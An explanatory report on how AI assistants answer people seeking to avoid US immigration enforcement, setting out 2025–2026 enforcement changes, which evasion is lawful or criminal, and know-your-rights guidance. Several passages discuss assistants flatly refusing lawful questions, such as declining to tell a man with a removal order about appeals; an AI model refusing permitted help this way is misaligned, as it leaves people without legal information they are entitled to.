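# How AI assistants respond to requests to avoid immigration enforcement

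## Immigration enforcement since 2025 and the people who ask chatbots about it

People living in the United States without lawful immigration status, usually called undocumented, ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how to avoid raids, detention and deportation. So do their relatives, employers and pastors. Undocumented people entered the country without inspection or stayed after their visas ran out. They hope to avoid US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports people inside the country.

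Their questions differ a great deal, and an assistant has reason to treat them differently even when the people asking all want to avoid being taken away. A woman might ask whether she may refuse to open her door to ICE. That is a question about what the law allows anyone to do at home, citizen or not, and legal aid groups print the answer on pocket cards. A man with a removal order (the decision that requires a person to leave the country) might ask where he can stay so that ICE cannot find him. He wants help defeating a decision the government has already made, and anyone who hides him may commit the federal crime of harboring. But he may still be able to appeal the order or reopen the case, and an assistant that flatly declines won't tell him about those lawful options.

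Other people ask how to prepare a family for a parent's detention, where raids have been reported nearby, whether to skip an ICE check-in or a court hearing, or whether a church may house a family with a removal order. Some go further and ask for false papers to get a job or ways to physically stop an arrest. Most of these requests involve evasion, meaning conduct meant to keep officers from finding or removing someone, and some evasion is lawful.

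### From arrest to removal

Removal is the legal term for deportation, and it usually starts with an arrest. A local jail may hand ICE someone whom police arrested for something else. Officers may also wait outside a home or workplace, arrest someone who has come in for a scheduled check-in, or stop people on the street and in traffic. The Deportation Data Project, a research group at Berkeley and UCLA that obtains ICE's case records, found that arrests quadrupled in the first nine months of President Trump's second term, while street arrests rose elevenfold (Deportation Data Updates, 2026, *Report on First Nine Months of Immigration Enforcement Under Trump II*). Arrests of people with no criminal conviction rose sevenfold.

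For an arrest planned in advance, officers generally carry an administrative warrant, which an immigration officer signs. A judicial warrant is signed by a judge or magistrate and can authorize entry into a home. It matters which warrant the officers have when a person answers the door, because an administrative warrant has traditionally given them no right to enter without consent. Since 2025, ICE has disputed that limit for people who already have removal orders. When Congress debated enforcement funding in 2026, Democrats wanted to require immigration officers to get a judicial warrant before entering a home, States Newsroom reported, but Republican leaders left every such limit out of the bill.

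After an arrest, ICE either detains the person or releases them under supervision. Detention is meant to make sure that people appear at their hearings and then obey a removal order, as Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* explains, rather than to punish them. ICE was monitoring 183,181 people outside detention on July 11, 2026, according to TRAC, a data research group at Syracuse University. People under supervision have to keep reporting to the agency that may arrest them, so some of them wonder whether to skip a check-in.

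The case goes to an immigration court, which is part of the Justice Department rather than the judicial branch. The government files a charge, and a judge decides whether the person is removable and whether some protection, such as asylum, applies. Anyone may bring a lawyer, but the government generally does not pay for one. The wait can be very long. USAFacts' *Immigration enforcement* counted 3.8 million pending cases in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025 and 557 judges, which was 24% fewer judges than at the previous year's peak.

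A case can end with permission to stay, a removal order, or voluntary departure, in which the person agrees to leave and avoids a formal order. A judge will often order someone removed if they miss a hearing. The losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of the Justice Department, and a noncitizen who loses there can usually ask a federal appeals court to review the order. ICE can carry out a removal order once it is final. Some people never see a judge, because the law lets officers order the removal of certain recent arrivals.

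### What changed from January 2025

For years, the government's guidance to officers was to avoid arrests at schools, churches and hospitals except in unusual circumstances. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, withdrew that guidance in January 2025, in the first days of the new administration. Families could no longer count on officers staying away from these places, though not every church or clinic became a target. Immigration courtrooms and check-ins also became places of arrest that year.

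A tax and spending law of July 2025 set aside roughly $170 billion for immigration enforcement and border security. ICE received $75 billion of that, with $45 billion for detention space and nearly $30 billion for arrests, transport, deportations and staff. A second law, the Secure America Act of June 10, 2026, gave ICE another $38.53 billion, Customs and Border Protection (CBP, the border agency) $26.02 billion, and the secretary of homeland security $5 billion, all to last through September 2029. Much of the campaign therefore does not depend on the next annual budget.

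The large city operations began in Los Angeles in June 2025, with armed and masked agents at car washes, farms, bus stops and hardware store parking lots. Chicago followed in the autumn, and Minneapolis that winter. In January 2026, during the Minneapolis operation, federal officers shot and killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Congress then fought over DHS funding for almost six months (AP, 2026). Markwayne Mullin took over DHS in March and moved away from the confrontational raids of his predecessor, Kristi Noem, according to Michigan Public's *Immigration arrests soar, hitting 50,000 in July* (2026). Arrests still rose to new monthly records that summer.

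#### The Supreme Court and roving stops

The most important court order for people asking whether ICE can stop them in the street came out of the Los Angeles operation. To detain a person briefly for questioning, an immigration officer needs reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the person is in the country unlawfully. On July 11, 2025, a federal district court found that agents were probably not meeting that standard. It barred them from making stops in the Los Angeles area based only on some combination of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and the kind of work a person does.

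On September 8 the Supreme Court suspended that injunction during the appeal, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). The vote was 6–3, and the Court gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote in an opinion no other justice joined. He thought the plaintiffs probably lacked standing to seek an injunction because they could not show that officers were likely to stop them again. He also thought the four factors, combined with the large number of undocumented people in the region, could amount to reasonable suspicion. In his view, ethnicity could be a relevant factor but was not enough by itself.

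Kavanaugh then weighed the harm on each side. He wrote that the wish of people unlawfully in the country to avoid being stopped is "ultimately an interest in evading the law", and so does not carry much weight. Officers, he said, question citizens and lawful residents briefly and let them go. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, responded with evidence from the record. Agents had made nearly 2,800 arrests in about a month, often seizing people before asking them anything. At a tow yard in Montebello, a US citizen named Jason Gavidia told agents three times that he was American. They pushed him against a fence and twisted his arm, released him only after he produced his identity card, and never gave the card back.

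His case is hard to reconcile with Kavanaugh's description of a brief stop, and more cases followed. *This Week by the {Immigration} Numbers (October 31, 2026)* (Kocher, 2026) reports that ProPublica had documented at least 519 citizens detained by immigration agents between January 2025 and October 21, 2026. ProPublica counts any citizen held against their will for any length of time, and it considers its total almost certainly too low. *Vasquez Perdomo* is an interim order that did not declare such stops lawful, so a chatbot would be wrong to tell a user that the Supreme Court had approved racial profiling. It would also be wrong to say that ICE may never consider ethnicity.

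#### Detention without bond

The other large change is to who can be released on bond after an arrest. One provision of immigration law lets officials detain a person during removal proceedings but also allows release on bond, money that secures the person's return to court. Another requires detention of "applicants for admission", generally with no bond. For almost three decades the government applied the first provision to people arrested inside the country. In July 2025 DHS decided that anyone who had entered without lawful admission was still an applicant for admission, even after living in the country for twenty years. That reading does not cover people who came on a visa and overstayed, because an officer admitted them.

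The Board of Immigration Appeals adopted the new reading that September in a decision that binds immigration judges, as the Los Angeles Times' *Top immigration court rules judges can deny bond to millions of immigrants* (2025) reported. Detainees instead filed tens of thousands of lawsuits in the ordinary federal courts. By February 2026, hundreds of judges had ruled more than 4,400 times that the government was holding people unlawfully, according to a Reuters count in KSL's *Supreme Court to weigh Trump's mandatory immigration detention policy*. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the policy have also rejected it.

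In February 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held instead that the statute does require detention. In July a different panel held that the Constitution nonetheless requires a bond hearing within 90 days. The full court took over that case and ruled 10–7 for the government on October 23, 2026. The three men in the case had lived in the country for between 14 and 22 years when traffic stops led to their detention. The majority accepted that the Due Process Clause protects them, but reasoned that Congress had made detention depend on how a person entered the country, so findings about danger or flight risk at a hearing would not affect the outcome. The conservative site RedState's *'Not a National Game of Red Rover'* (2026) notes that the court left room for challenges over excessive delay, an improper purpose, or a removal that is no longer realistically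 possible.

The ruling affects people well beyond those three states because ICE sends detainees there from all over the country, as States Newsroom's *Appeals court reverses decision on immigrant detention, leaving no-bond policy in place* (2026) noted at an earlier stage of the case. Texas and Louisiana alone hold about 24,000 detainees by TRAC's figures, more than a third of the national total. The Supreme Court agreed on October 1 to decide the dispute over the statute in the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian whom officers arrested in Massachusetts as he drove to work. The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026) reports that argument is expected early in 2027 and a ruling by the end of June. Until then, the answer to "can I get out on bond?" depends partly on where ICE is holding the detainee.

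Detention also changes what people do with their cases. The chance of release within two months of an arrest fell from 16% to 3% in the first nine months of the campaign, while voluntary departures rose more than twentyfold. The Deportation Data Project says the drop in releases "perhaps" explains the rise in departures, and that caution seems right. Conditions in detention may also play a part. In fiscal year 2026, 37 people died in ICE custody, the most in the agency's history.

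### Arrests, detention and removals in figures

DHS reported 483,200 ICE deportations and more than 491,000 arrests in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, both records. Nearly 475,000 of the arrests were administrative, meaning they were for civil immigration violations rather than crimes. August was the busiest month on record, with 50,925 arrests. These numbers come from CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high as Trump faces reckoning*, which also found that in July, for the first time in Trump's current term, more than half of the people ICE arrested had neither a conviction nor a pending charge.

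Nobody seriously doubts that ICE is deporting many more people than in 2024, but the size of the increase is less clear than official figures suggest. Using individual case records, TRAC found that only 63% of deportations in July and August 2026 were formal removals, and that the rest were voluntary departures and returns. The baseline is also uncertain. DHS puts the previous year's figure at 442,640, while the Migration Policy Institute's *A New Era of Immigration Enforcement Unfolds in the U.S. Interior* estimated about 340,000, and DHS has issued no detailed tables for activity after November 2024. Comparisons with President Biden's term are even less reliable, because his administration also carried out more than two million expulsions under Title 42, a public health rule. *ICE Touts Record Arrest Numbers Days After Trump Called Policy ‘Too Tough’* (Rahman, 2026) relays a warning that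 these expulsions do not count as removals.

ICE held 65,765 people on July 11, 2026, and 70.6% of them had no criminal conviction. Congress requires the agency to publish these figures twice a month, but on December 1 the July count was still the latest available, according to IBTimes UK's *'That's Called a Concentration Camp'*. Sawyer (2026), in *ICE Detention Charts, Updated*, used records that researchers won through a lawsuit to count 65,861 detainees on August 5, below the peak of 71,078 in mid-January. ICE was equipped to hold about 40,000 when the administration took office.

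The political mood has turned somewhat against the crackdown. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterms, Trump said it had been "too tough", and 58% of voters in the CBS exit poll thought it had gone too far. But ICE officials had instructions to aim for about 19,000 arrests a week, well above the summer's pace, and officials told CBS they expected no slowdown.

### Who asks, and how a chatbot comes to answer

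The government estimates that at least 15 million people are in the country unlawfully. Their citizen children and spouses also have reason to ask chatbots about enforcement, as do congregations and citizens who fear a stop like Gavidia's.

Many of them will ask an AI. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 42% of Americans use chatbots to search for information, Lind (2026) reported in *The Throughline* for Documented, a New York newsroom that serves immigrants. Lind adds that more people may be reading AI answers without knowing it, since Google places them above its search results. Illinois Legal Aid Online, a nonprofit that publishes free legal information, had served 65,000 users on its Spanish-language site by late summer 2026, and immigration had become the most-searched topic there. But its director, Teri Ross, said in Illinois News Connection's *AI Helps Close the Spanish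 Legal Information Gap in IL* that traffic was falling as people turned to ChatGPT and Google's summaries, even though the need stayed high. Neither source measures how many people ask chatbots about immigration, since Pew asked about searching in general and Ross described only one organization. Still, people probably do use chatbots for immigration questions, especially if they have no lawyer and need an answer in Spanish quickly.

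Whether the chatbot answers depends largely on earlier decisions by its developer and the business that offers it. A developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, which teaches it the outline of immigration law but not rulings issued after the text ends (some products search the web to fill the gap). The developer then rewards some replies over others, which shapes what the model helps with, what it declines and when it recommends a lawyer. Written rules guide that training. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and a model specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describes how the model should behave. A business that builds a product on the model, known as an operator, adds instructions that the user normally cannot see. A legal aid group might tell the model to explain tenants' and immigrants' rights in plain Spanish, while a bank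 might tell it to discuss only accounts. Some products also run a separate filter that can block a reply. Products that run on the same model might therefore give the woman at the door a full answer, an answer with a referral to a legal aid group, or a refusal.

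## Which ways of avoiding immigration enforcement are lawful

People who call someone "illegal" may mean that she has no permission to be in the country, that she crossed the border unlawfully, or that she has since broken some other law, perhaps by buying a false work permit. The law treats these very differently. An assistant that confuses them might refuse to help someone who has committed no crime, or wrongly tell someone that her being undocumented is not a crime.

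### Presence, entry and re-entry

Being in the country without permission is generally a civil violation. The government can arrest, detain and deport a person for it, but cannot prosecute them and send them to prison. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), a challenge to a state immigration law, the Supreme Court stated the general rule that a noncitizen who could be deported commits no crime just by staying in the country. The Court also struck down the part of Arizona's law that made it a crime for undocumented people to work, because Congress had decided against criminal penalties for the workers themselves. Someone who works without a permit therefore commits no federal crime by working, though they may have committed one to get the job.

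Under 8 U.S.C. 1325, it is a crime to enter the United States anywhere other than an official crossing, to avoid inspection, or to get in by a deliberate falsehood. A first offense carries up to six months in prison. Overstaying a tourist visa is not a crime under this statute.

Returning without permission after a removal is a felony under 8 U.S.C. 1326, punishable by up to two years in prison, or far more for people with certain convictions. The offense also covers a previously deported person whom officers find in the country. The general rule from *Arizona* does not protect that person, because being in the country is part of the crime.

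Courts too sometimes fail to distinguish illegal entry from remaining without permission. In *United States v. Welcome* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana described entering illegally "and remaining without permission" as an offense under section 1325, which covers only the entry.

### Crimes a person may commit after arriving

A removal order can turn staying into a crime. Under 8 U.S.C. 1253, prosecutors must show that the order is final and that it rests on one of the grounds for deportation in section 1227(a). They must also show that the person did one of these things:

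- willfully failed to leave within 90 days
- willfully failed to apply in good faith for travel documents
- acted in order to prevent or hamper the departure
- willfully failed to appear for removal when and where officers required it

The maximum sentence in the U.S. Code is four years, or ten for some people, including those deportable for certain crimes.

Whether willfully staying after a removal order is a crime depends partly on the ground for the order. The crime covers people ordered removed under section 1227(a), which mostly concerns people whom an officer once admitted, such as visa overstayers. The government normally charges someone who crossed without inspection as inadmissible, under a different section, and under the statute's wording that person does not commit this crime by staying. The Justice Department's summary, *Willful Failure Or Refusal To Depart*, omits this limit,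 so an assistant that relied on it could easily overstate the offense. But the civil penalty for willfully staying, which the U.S. Code sets at up to $500 a day before inflation adjustments, applies to anyone with a final order.

Taking "proper steps" to cancel a removal order, gain an exemption from it or get out of custody also doesn't violate the failure-to-depart law. Prosecutors seldom use this law. TRAC's *Penalties related to removal* counted 10 prosecutions in the first half of fiscal year 2026, a year of record deportations.

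The same statute makes it a separate offense to willfully violate supervision conditions, such as required check-ins, after a removal order. The offense is punishable by up to a year in prison, whatever the ground for the order.

#### The duty to register

Noncitizens who only live quietly in the country now risk prosecution under an old registration law. Since 1940, Congress has required most noncitizens aged 14 or over who stay for 30 days to register and give fingerprints, but from 1950 people who had entered without inspection had no form for doing so. DHS created one in a March 2025 rule that took effect in April, and DHS's *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026) made the rule final on June 29, 2026. Willful failure to register carries up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. Registered adults must carry proof of registration, and people subject to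 the law must report a new address within ten days. Breaking either rule is also a misdemeanor, with up to 30 days in prison.

Most undocumented people do not need to file the new registration form. A visa holder's arrival record counts as registration even after the visa expires, and so does the document that opens a case in immigration court. DHS estimates that 2.2 million to 3.2 million people remain unregistered, according to Financial Express' *Millions of immigrants in US may have to register personal data*.

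Prosecutors must still prove that the failure was willful. In *Welcome*, the court dismissed charges against five men because the government had not shown probable cause that they knew about the duty and meant to avoid it. Prosecutors argued that entering illegally and not informing officials was enough. The court rejected this because everyone who entered that way would automatically be guilty on the 31st day, and the word "willfully" would have no effect. The government appealed at least two of the dismissals.

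Other defendants have fared worse. *ICE uses Japanese American internment era law to prosecute immigrants in Alabama* (General, 2026) cites court records showing that at least 27 people were charged in Alabama in 2025. Many of those cases began with the kind of citation officers issue for minor offenses on federal land. Paying the fine, often about $200 or less, counts as an admission of guilt and leaves a criminal record.

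If an assistant tells a user about the duty to register, a later failure to do so may count as willful because the user knew about the duty. But registering gives the government the user's address, and DHS describes better information about where people live as a benefit of the rule. *The New Alien Registration Requirement*, by lawyers at the firm Hunton, warns that undocumented people who comply may face detention and removal. An assistant can explain both risks, but someone deciding whether to register needs a lawyer.

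#### False papers, false claims and force

A person commits document fraud by knowingly making, using or possessing a forged visa, work permit or similar immigration document. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1546) also sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for using a false identity document to pass the check that employers must make on new workers. Knowingly using a real person's identity can add a mandatory two years. The worker in *Arizona*, who faced no criminal penalty for working, could therefore still face prison for showing his employer false papers.

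Falsely and willfully claiming to be a US citizen is also a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison. The immigration penalty is often worse, since a false claim made to get a job or a public benefit can permanently bar a person from a green card. Immigrants with legal status can also be charged. In 2026 the Justice Department brought election charges against 16 noncitizens, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Justice Department Announces Charges Involving 16 Aliens for Election Crimes* lists among them several lawful permanent residents accused of claiming citizenship to vote.

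*Know Your Rights* (2025), from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, a nonprofit that trains lawyers and advocates, explains that a person questioned by ICE may decline to say where they were born. But if they falsely say they were born in the United States, they may have committed a crime.

Using force against officers is the most clearly unlawful way to avoid enforcement. Under 18 U.S.C. 111, a person may not forcibly assault, resist, impede or interfere with a federal officer performing official duties. Simple assault carries up to one year in prison, assault with physical contact up to eight, and assault that involves a weapon or causes injury up to 20. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Feola* (1975) that the government need not prove the defendant knew the victim was a federal officer. An honest mistake about who was attacking may still support a claim of self-defense, which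 matters when agents wear masks and plain clothes. Because the statute requires force, it does not cover keeping a door shut or staying silent.

### What happens to someone who misses a hearing

Missing an immigration court hearing is not in itself a crime, but the judge will usually order removal in the person's absence (in absentia). The U.S. Code requires this once the government has shown that it gave written notice and that the person is removable. Notice to the last address the person provided is enough, and the court does not have to notify someone who failed to provide an address as the Code requires.

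Immigration judges have little room to give people who miss a hearing another chance. In *Matter of Mario Alberto Laurent Castro* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals held that a judge was wrong to postpone the case of a man who did not appear. In a later case, a judge set the proceedings aside, and the Board rejected that too, writing that a judge in this position "has no discretion to do anything other than" order removal.

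These in absentia orders have become very common. NPR's *New immigration court tactic leads to huge lines and chaos in Miami* (2026) reported about 56,000 in June and more than 54,000 in July, roughly 60% more than a few months earlier. NPR (2025) found that some people stay away because they fear arrest at court. But many of the recent orders came from mass hearings that courts scheduled at short notice. KPBS's *Deportations spiking due to fast-tracked immigration court hearings, data show* (2026) compared two days in the same week for one San Diego judge. On an ordinary day, with hearings set about five months ahead, the judge heard 27 cases and issued no in absentia orders. On a mass-hearing day, with 30 days' notice, the judge heard 90 cases and issued 51.

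One judge's week cannot prove that short notice causes absences, but the national figures are consistent with it. The share of people missing hearings doubled from about 20% to 40% between January 2025 and June 2026 as notice times shrank, according to AP's *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026). GAO, the government's audit office, found that the courts do not systematically record who appears, so these percentages are estimates. AP also described a man who missed a hearing in Seattle after a vehicle accident broke both his legs, and a lawyer in Chicago said that judges had ordered people removed while they were in the court building looking for the right room. A user who tells a chatbot "I missed court" may not have been trying to avoid enforcement.

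*¿Lo ordenaron deportado por faltar a una audiencia?* (Lerner, 2026) tells Spanish-speaking readers about two ways to undo an in absentia deportation order. A person can file a motion within 180 days if exceptional circumstances kept them from the hearing, such as serious illness or the death of a spouse, child or parent. They can file at any time if they never received proper notice, or if they were in federal or state custody and missed the hearing through no fault of their own. While pending, either motion stops the deportation.

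The Board narrowed both routes in October 2026. It held that judges need not accept a person's sworn account of why they were absent, rejecting a more generous rule that had applied in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. Three days later it held that if a hearing notice comes back in the mail and the court has only one address for the person, the court need not take further steps to reach them, according to the summary in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedent Decisions Since 2025*. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC immigration courts are ground-zero for a new deportation tool* that the Supreme Court had earlier that year left in place a ruling that required extra efforts after returned mail. The Board's decision reduces that ruling's practical value.

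A lawyer told the Dallas Observer that fear of arrest is "categorically not a reasonable cause" to reopen the case of someone who skipped court. The removal order that follows usually ends any asylum claim. If officials explained the consequences of missing court orally in a language the person understands, the order also blocks several other forms of relief for ten years, including cancellation of removal and voluntary departure. Justia's *Orders of Removal Following Failure to Appear for Legal Proceedings* describes these two as relief that people often seek.

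### Sorting the eight requests

The table below groups eight requests an assistant might receive according to the conduct the user is considering. Asking about any of this conduct is lawful. "Asserting a right" means using a protection the law gives against officers, while a "lawful precaution" is something anyone may do to prepare or stay informed.

| Request | Group | A fact that would change the answer |
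|---|---|---|
| 1. May I refuse to open the door to ICE? | Asserting a right | Officers have a judicial warrant that authorizes entry. Forcibly resisting them would be a crime. |
| 2. How do I prepare my family for my detention? | Lawful precaution | The plan includes false documents or hiding from a final removal order. |
| 3. Where near me have raids been reported? | Lawful precaution | The user wants the information to help a particular person escape an arrest. |
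| 4. Should I skip my ICE check-in or court hearing? | Turns on facts | The user is under supervision after a removal order, so willfully missing a required check-in is a crime. |
| 5. Where can I stay so that ICE cannot find me, given a removal order? | Turns on facts | The order is final and rests on a section 1227(a) ground, so hiding to prevent departure is a crime. |
| 6. May our church house a family with a removal order? | Turns on facts | The church conceals the family instead of housing them openly. |
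| 7. How do I get false papers for a job? | Crime | The user wants to know how to apply for a genuine work permit. |
| 8. How do we physically stop an arrest? | Crime | The group will protest or call a lawyer, and will not obstruct the officers. |

The request about skipping an appointment needs the most care, because "check-in" and "hearing" can sound like the same thing to a frightened person. Missing a hearing generally leads to a removal order. Missing a check-in while a case is pending may lead to arrest or the loss of a bond, but the crime of breaking supervision applies after a removal order. The user can ask in advance for another date for either one, and may be able to ask to appear remotely, but the original appointment stands until someone grants the request. An assistant should not suggest that filing a request is enough, since AP watched a judge in Harlingen, Texas, refuse several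 people who wanted more time.

The man with the removal order comes close to the criminal group. If his appeal is pending and the order is not final, he may have no duty to leave yet, and staying with a cousin could be lawful. Once the order is final, he faces the daily civil penalty for willfully staying in the country. He may also commit one crime by not reporting his new address and another by disappearing from ICE supervision. Hiding may be the felony of hampering his departure, depending on the ground for his order, which he may not know. An assistant therefore cannot help him hide and honestly call it lawful, but it can explain how to find out whether the order is final and whether a court might reopen the case.

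Housing or warning other people raises the separate question of harboring, which depends largely on whether there was concealment and on how the court defines harboring. Looking up public reports of a raid to take another route to work is much safer legally than directing a wanted person away from officers.

Rewording a request for false papers or help with physical resistance doesn't make the conduct lawful. Calling a forged card a "replacement", for example, doesn't change what the user would do with it. If the user needs a job, an assistant can instead explain that they might be eligible for a real work permit, for example through a pending asylum claim.

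### A violation that continues from day to day

One could instead sort these requests by whether the offense has already happened. Attorney-client privilege makes a similar distinction, covering what a client says about a past crime but not a request for help committing a future one. An assistant might likewise explain the law to someone who has already broken it but refuse to help with the next offense.

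Unlawful presence fits badly into that division. A visa overstayer may have no past crime to hide and no plans to commit one, but he is violating civil law for as long as he stays, even if he does nothing. Any help that makes his life in the country easier, such as finding a bus timetable, could be said to prolong the violation. If an assistant refused to help any violation continue, it would have to refuse almost everything he asked.

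The criminal offenses also differ in how long a person can be prosecuted for them. Unlawful entry is generally complete once the person has crossed, and prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge. A woman who crossed once in 2006 therefore probably can't be prosecuted for the crossing, though ICE can still deport her. If she has never registered, she can still breach her duty to register by continuing not to do so. Returning after a removal is an offense that can continue for as long as the person remains in the country undiscovered.

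Even when someone is committing a continuing crime, an assistant can't decide whether to answer from that fact alone. A man who returned after being deported may be committing a felony by remaining in the country, but he can still legally refuse to let officers into his home without a valid warrant, just as a suspected burglar can. If he asks for a forged work permit, he is asking for help with a separate crime, one that someone who had only overstayed a visa would also be committing.

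## Know-your-rights guidance and the charge that it helps people evade arrest

For decades, legal aid groups have taught immigrants to keep their doors shut when ICE knocks. They do this through workshops, leaflets and "red cards", pocket cards that set out the holder's rights in English and another language. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC) advises everyone, including citizens, to carry one. Tom Homan, President Trump's "border czar", has described this kind of teaching as showing people how to escape arrest.

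### What the groups advise, and why

Most of the advice rests on two constitutional amendments. The Fourth forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fifth protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Undocumented people have both protections. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit against ICE, cites four federal appeals courts that have applied the Fourth Amendment to noncitizens.

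The groups' first advice is to stay silent about birthplace and immigration status, and to sign nothing before talking to a lawyer. The government can't deport someone without proof that they are a noncitizen, and the easiest proof to get is often the person's own answer. ILRC warns against showing officers a consular identity card for the same reason. It also suggests telling officers that one is using the right to silence, which is wise because the Supreme Court held in *Salinas v. Texas* (2013) that a person generally has to claim the Fifth Amendment privilege to rely on it.

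The right to remain silent has limits that don't fit on a know-your-rights pocket card. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give answers that could help convict them of a crime, such as unlawful entry, but an immigration judge in a civil case may hold their silence against them. In Texas, someone under lawful arrest who refuses to give their name, address or date of birth can be charged with a crime.

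#### At home

ILRC's main advice for the home is to keep the door closed, since officers may argue that opening it implied consent. The Fourth Amendment protects homes more strongly than almost anywhere else. Without consent or an emergency, officers generally need a warrant from a judge to enter. The Supreme Court expects that judge to be "neutral and detached" from the investigation. A resident can ask officers to slide the warrant under the door or hold it to a window, then check for a judge's signature, the correct address and a current date. A fenced yard may have the same protection as the house.

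None of this protects someone who steps outside, where officers may be waiting.

#### On the street and in a car

Federal law lets immigration officers arrest a person without a warrant if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get one. In one answer, ILRC says that officers need no warrant on the street, without mentioning the likelihood of escape. Later answers include that condition, but a chatbot that found only the first answer would give a user the wrong rule.

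Several judges have found that ICE probably ignores the escape requirement too. In May 2026 Judge Beryl Howell barred officers in Washington, D.C., from relying on ICE's written instructions for these arrests, partly because the instructions did not require officers to consider a person's ties to the community before deciding that he might flee, according to Associated Press' *Immigration enforcement guidance for warrantless arrests falls short, federal judge says* (2026). In November a judge in Montana found it highly likely that DHS had made at least 50 unlawful warrantless arrests there since July 31. *Trump immigration crackdown dealt blow as judge blocks warrantless arrests* (Bickerton, 2026) lists similar rulings from Colorado, Oregon, California and New York. A judge in Maryland followed on December 2, according to CBS News' *Judge grants motion to stop ICE from making warrantless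 arrests in Maryland*. These early orders apply in particular places, and they're more useful to a lawyer after an arrest than to a driver at the roadside, who won't win an argument there about whether he is likely to flee.

ILRC advises drivers to pull over slowly, never speed away, and lower the window only partway. Immigration officers need reasonable suspicion that someone in a car lacks legal status before they stop it, and they generally can't stop it for a traffic violation. They may order people out of the car for safety. Officers can search a car with consent, with a judicial warrant, or, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), with probable cause to believe that it contains contraband. ILRC's guidance omits this last exception. Drivers can still refuse consent, which makes it easier for a lawyer to challenge a search later.

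#### At work

Officers may enter the public areas of a business, such as a lobby, and make arrests there. To enter a locked room or a private office, they need a judicial warrant or the permission of someone in charge. ILRC encourages employers to mark private areas and train their staff. It also tells workers that they may refuse an order to join a line, because the purpose of the line is to check papers. This advice is sound for workers whom officers have no grounds to detain, but someone who is lawfully detained can't walk away.

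DHS treats construction sites as "open fields" that officers may enter without a warrant. Agents detained Leo Garcia Venegas, a US citizen, three times, including once when they walked into a nearly finished house in Alabama where he was working. Common Dreams' *'Huge Blow' to 'Lawless' Practices of Trump DHS* reported that a federal judge suspended the warrantless entry policy while his lawsuit continues. The judge also suspended a policy of holding people after they have shown proof of citizenship or lawful presence.

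### The ICE memo on entering homes

In September 2025 ILRC told readers that officers need consent or a judge's warrant to enter a home, even if someone inside has an old deportation order. But in a secret memo signed on May 12, 2025, Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, had allowed officers to force their way into a home to arrest a person with a final removal order, using only Form I-205, an administrative warrant of removal. Officers had to knock, identify themselves and give the people inside a reasonable chance to open the door before using "a necessary and reasonable amount of force".

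The public learned of the memo in January 2026 through a whistleblower. According to PBS's *Immigration officers claim sweeping power to enter homes without a judge's warrant*, the memo covers final orders from an immigration judge, the Board of Immigration Appeals or a federal judge. It therefore doesn't appear to cover people whose only removal order came from an immigration officer. It also excludes the federal court district covering Los Angeles, where a judge had ruled in *Kidd v. Mayorkas* (2024) that an administrative warrant isn't enough to enter a home.

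The memo reversed the government's position. In 2007 Michael Chertoff, then the homeland security secretary, told a senator that a warrant of removal does not carry the same authority to enter homes as a judge's warrant. Documents in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone* show that ICE was still teaching much the same in its basic training in 2021.

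In an opinion piece quoted in CBS News' *Legal scholars raise concerns about internal ICE policy authorizing entry into homes*, DHS general counsel Jimmy Percival argued that a person with a final removal order has "already seen a judge, presented his case, received due process". That isn't true of everyone the memo covers. *New ICE policy allows officers to enter homes without a judge's warrant* (Williams, 2026) notes that immigration judges ordered hundreds of thousands of people removed in their absence in 2025. Lawyers for Civil Rights cites research that courts had rescinded 15% of such orders issued between 2008 and 2018.

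Even in a fair hearing, an immigration judge decides whether someone must leave the country, not whether that person is likely to be inside a particular house. An ICE official then signs the warrant and ICE officers carry it out, so no independent judge reviews whether they may break down the door. This matters to other people in the house and to anyone whose house officers enter by mistake. In January 2026, officers in St. Paul, Minnesota, arrested a US citizen, ChongLy Scott Thao, in his home without a judicial warrant.

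#### What courts have said

A Minnesota judge soon ruled on one of these entries. Garrison Gibson, a Liberian man in Minneapolis, had been under a removal order since 2009. He had checked in with ICE about two weeks before agents broke through his front door with a battering ram. Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment and ordered Gibson's release, FOX 9's *Judge* reported.

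The government's best support is *Abel v. United States* (1960), in which the Supreme Court upheld the use of evidence that officers found after arresting a Soviet spy in his hotel room on an administrative warrant. But the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, because Abel had not challenged it in the lower courts. According to the legal publication Just Security, which describes the case law as sparse, a Texas judge wrote in 2021 that *Abel* "indicates" ICE may enter a home on such a warrant. In *Can ICE Enter a Home to Make an Arrest*, the Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr (2026) offered a "tentative take" that the policy is "likely wrong" but "not frivolous", which seems a fair reading of the cases. He also doubted that a court would get to decide the question, because the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue federal officers for damages.

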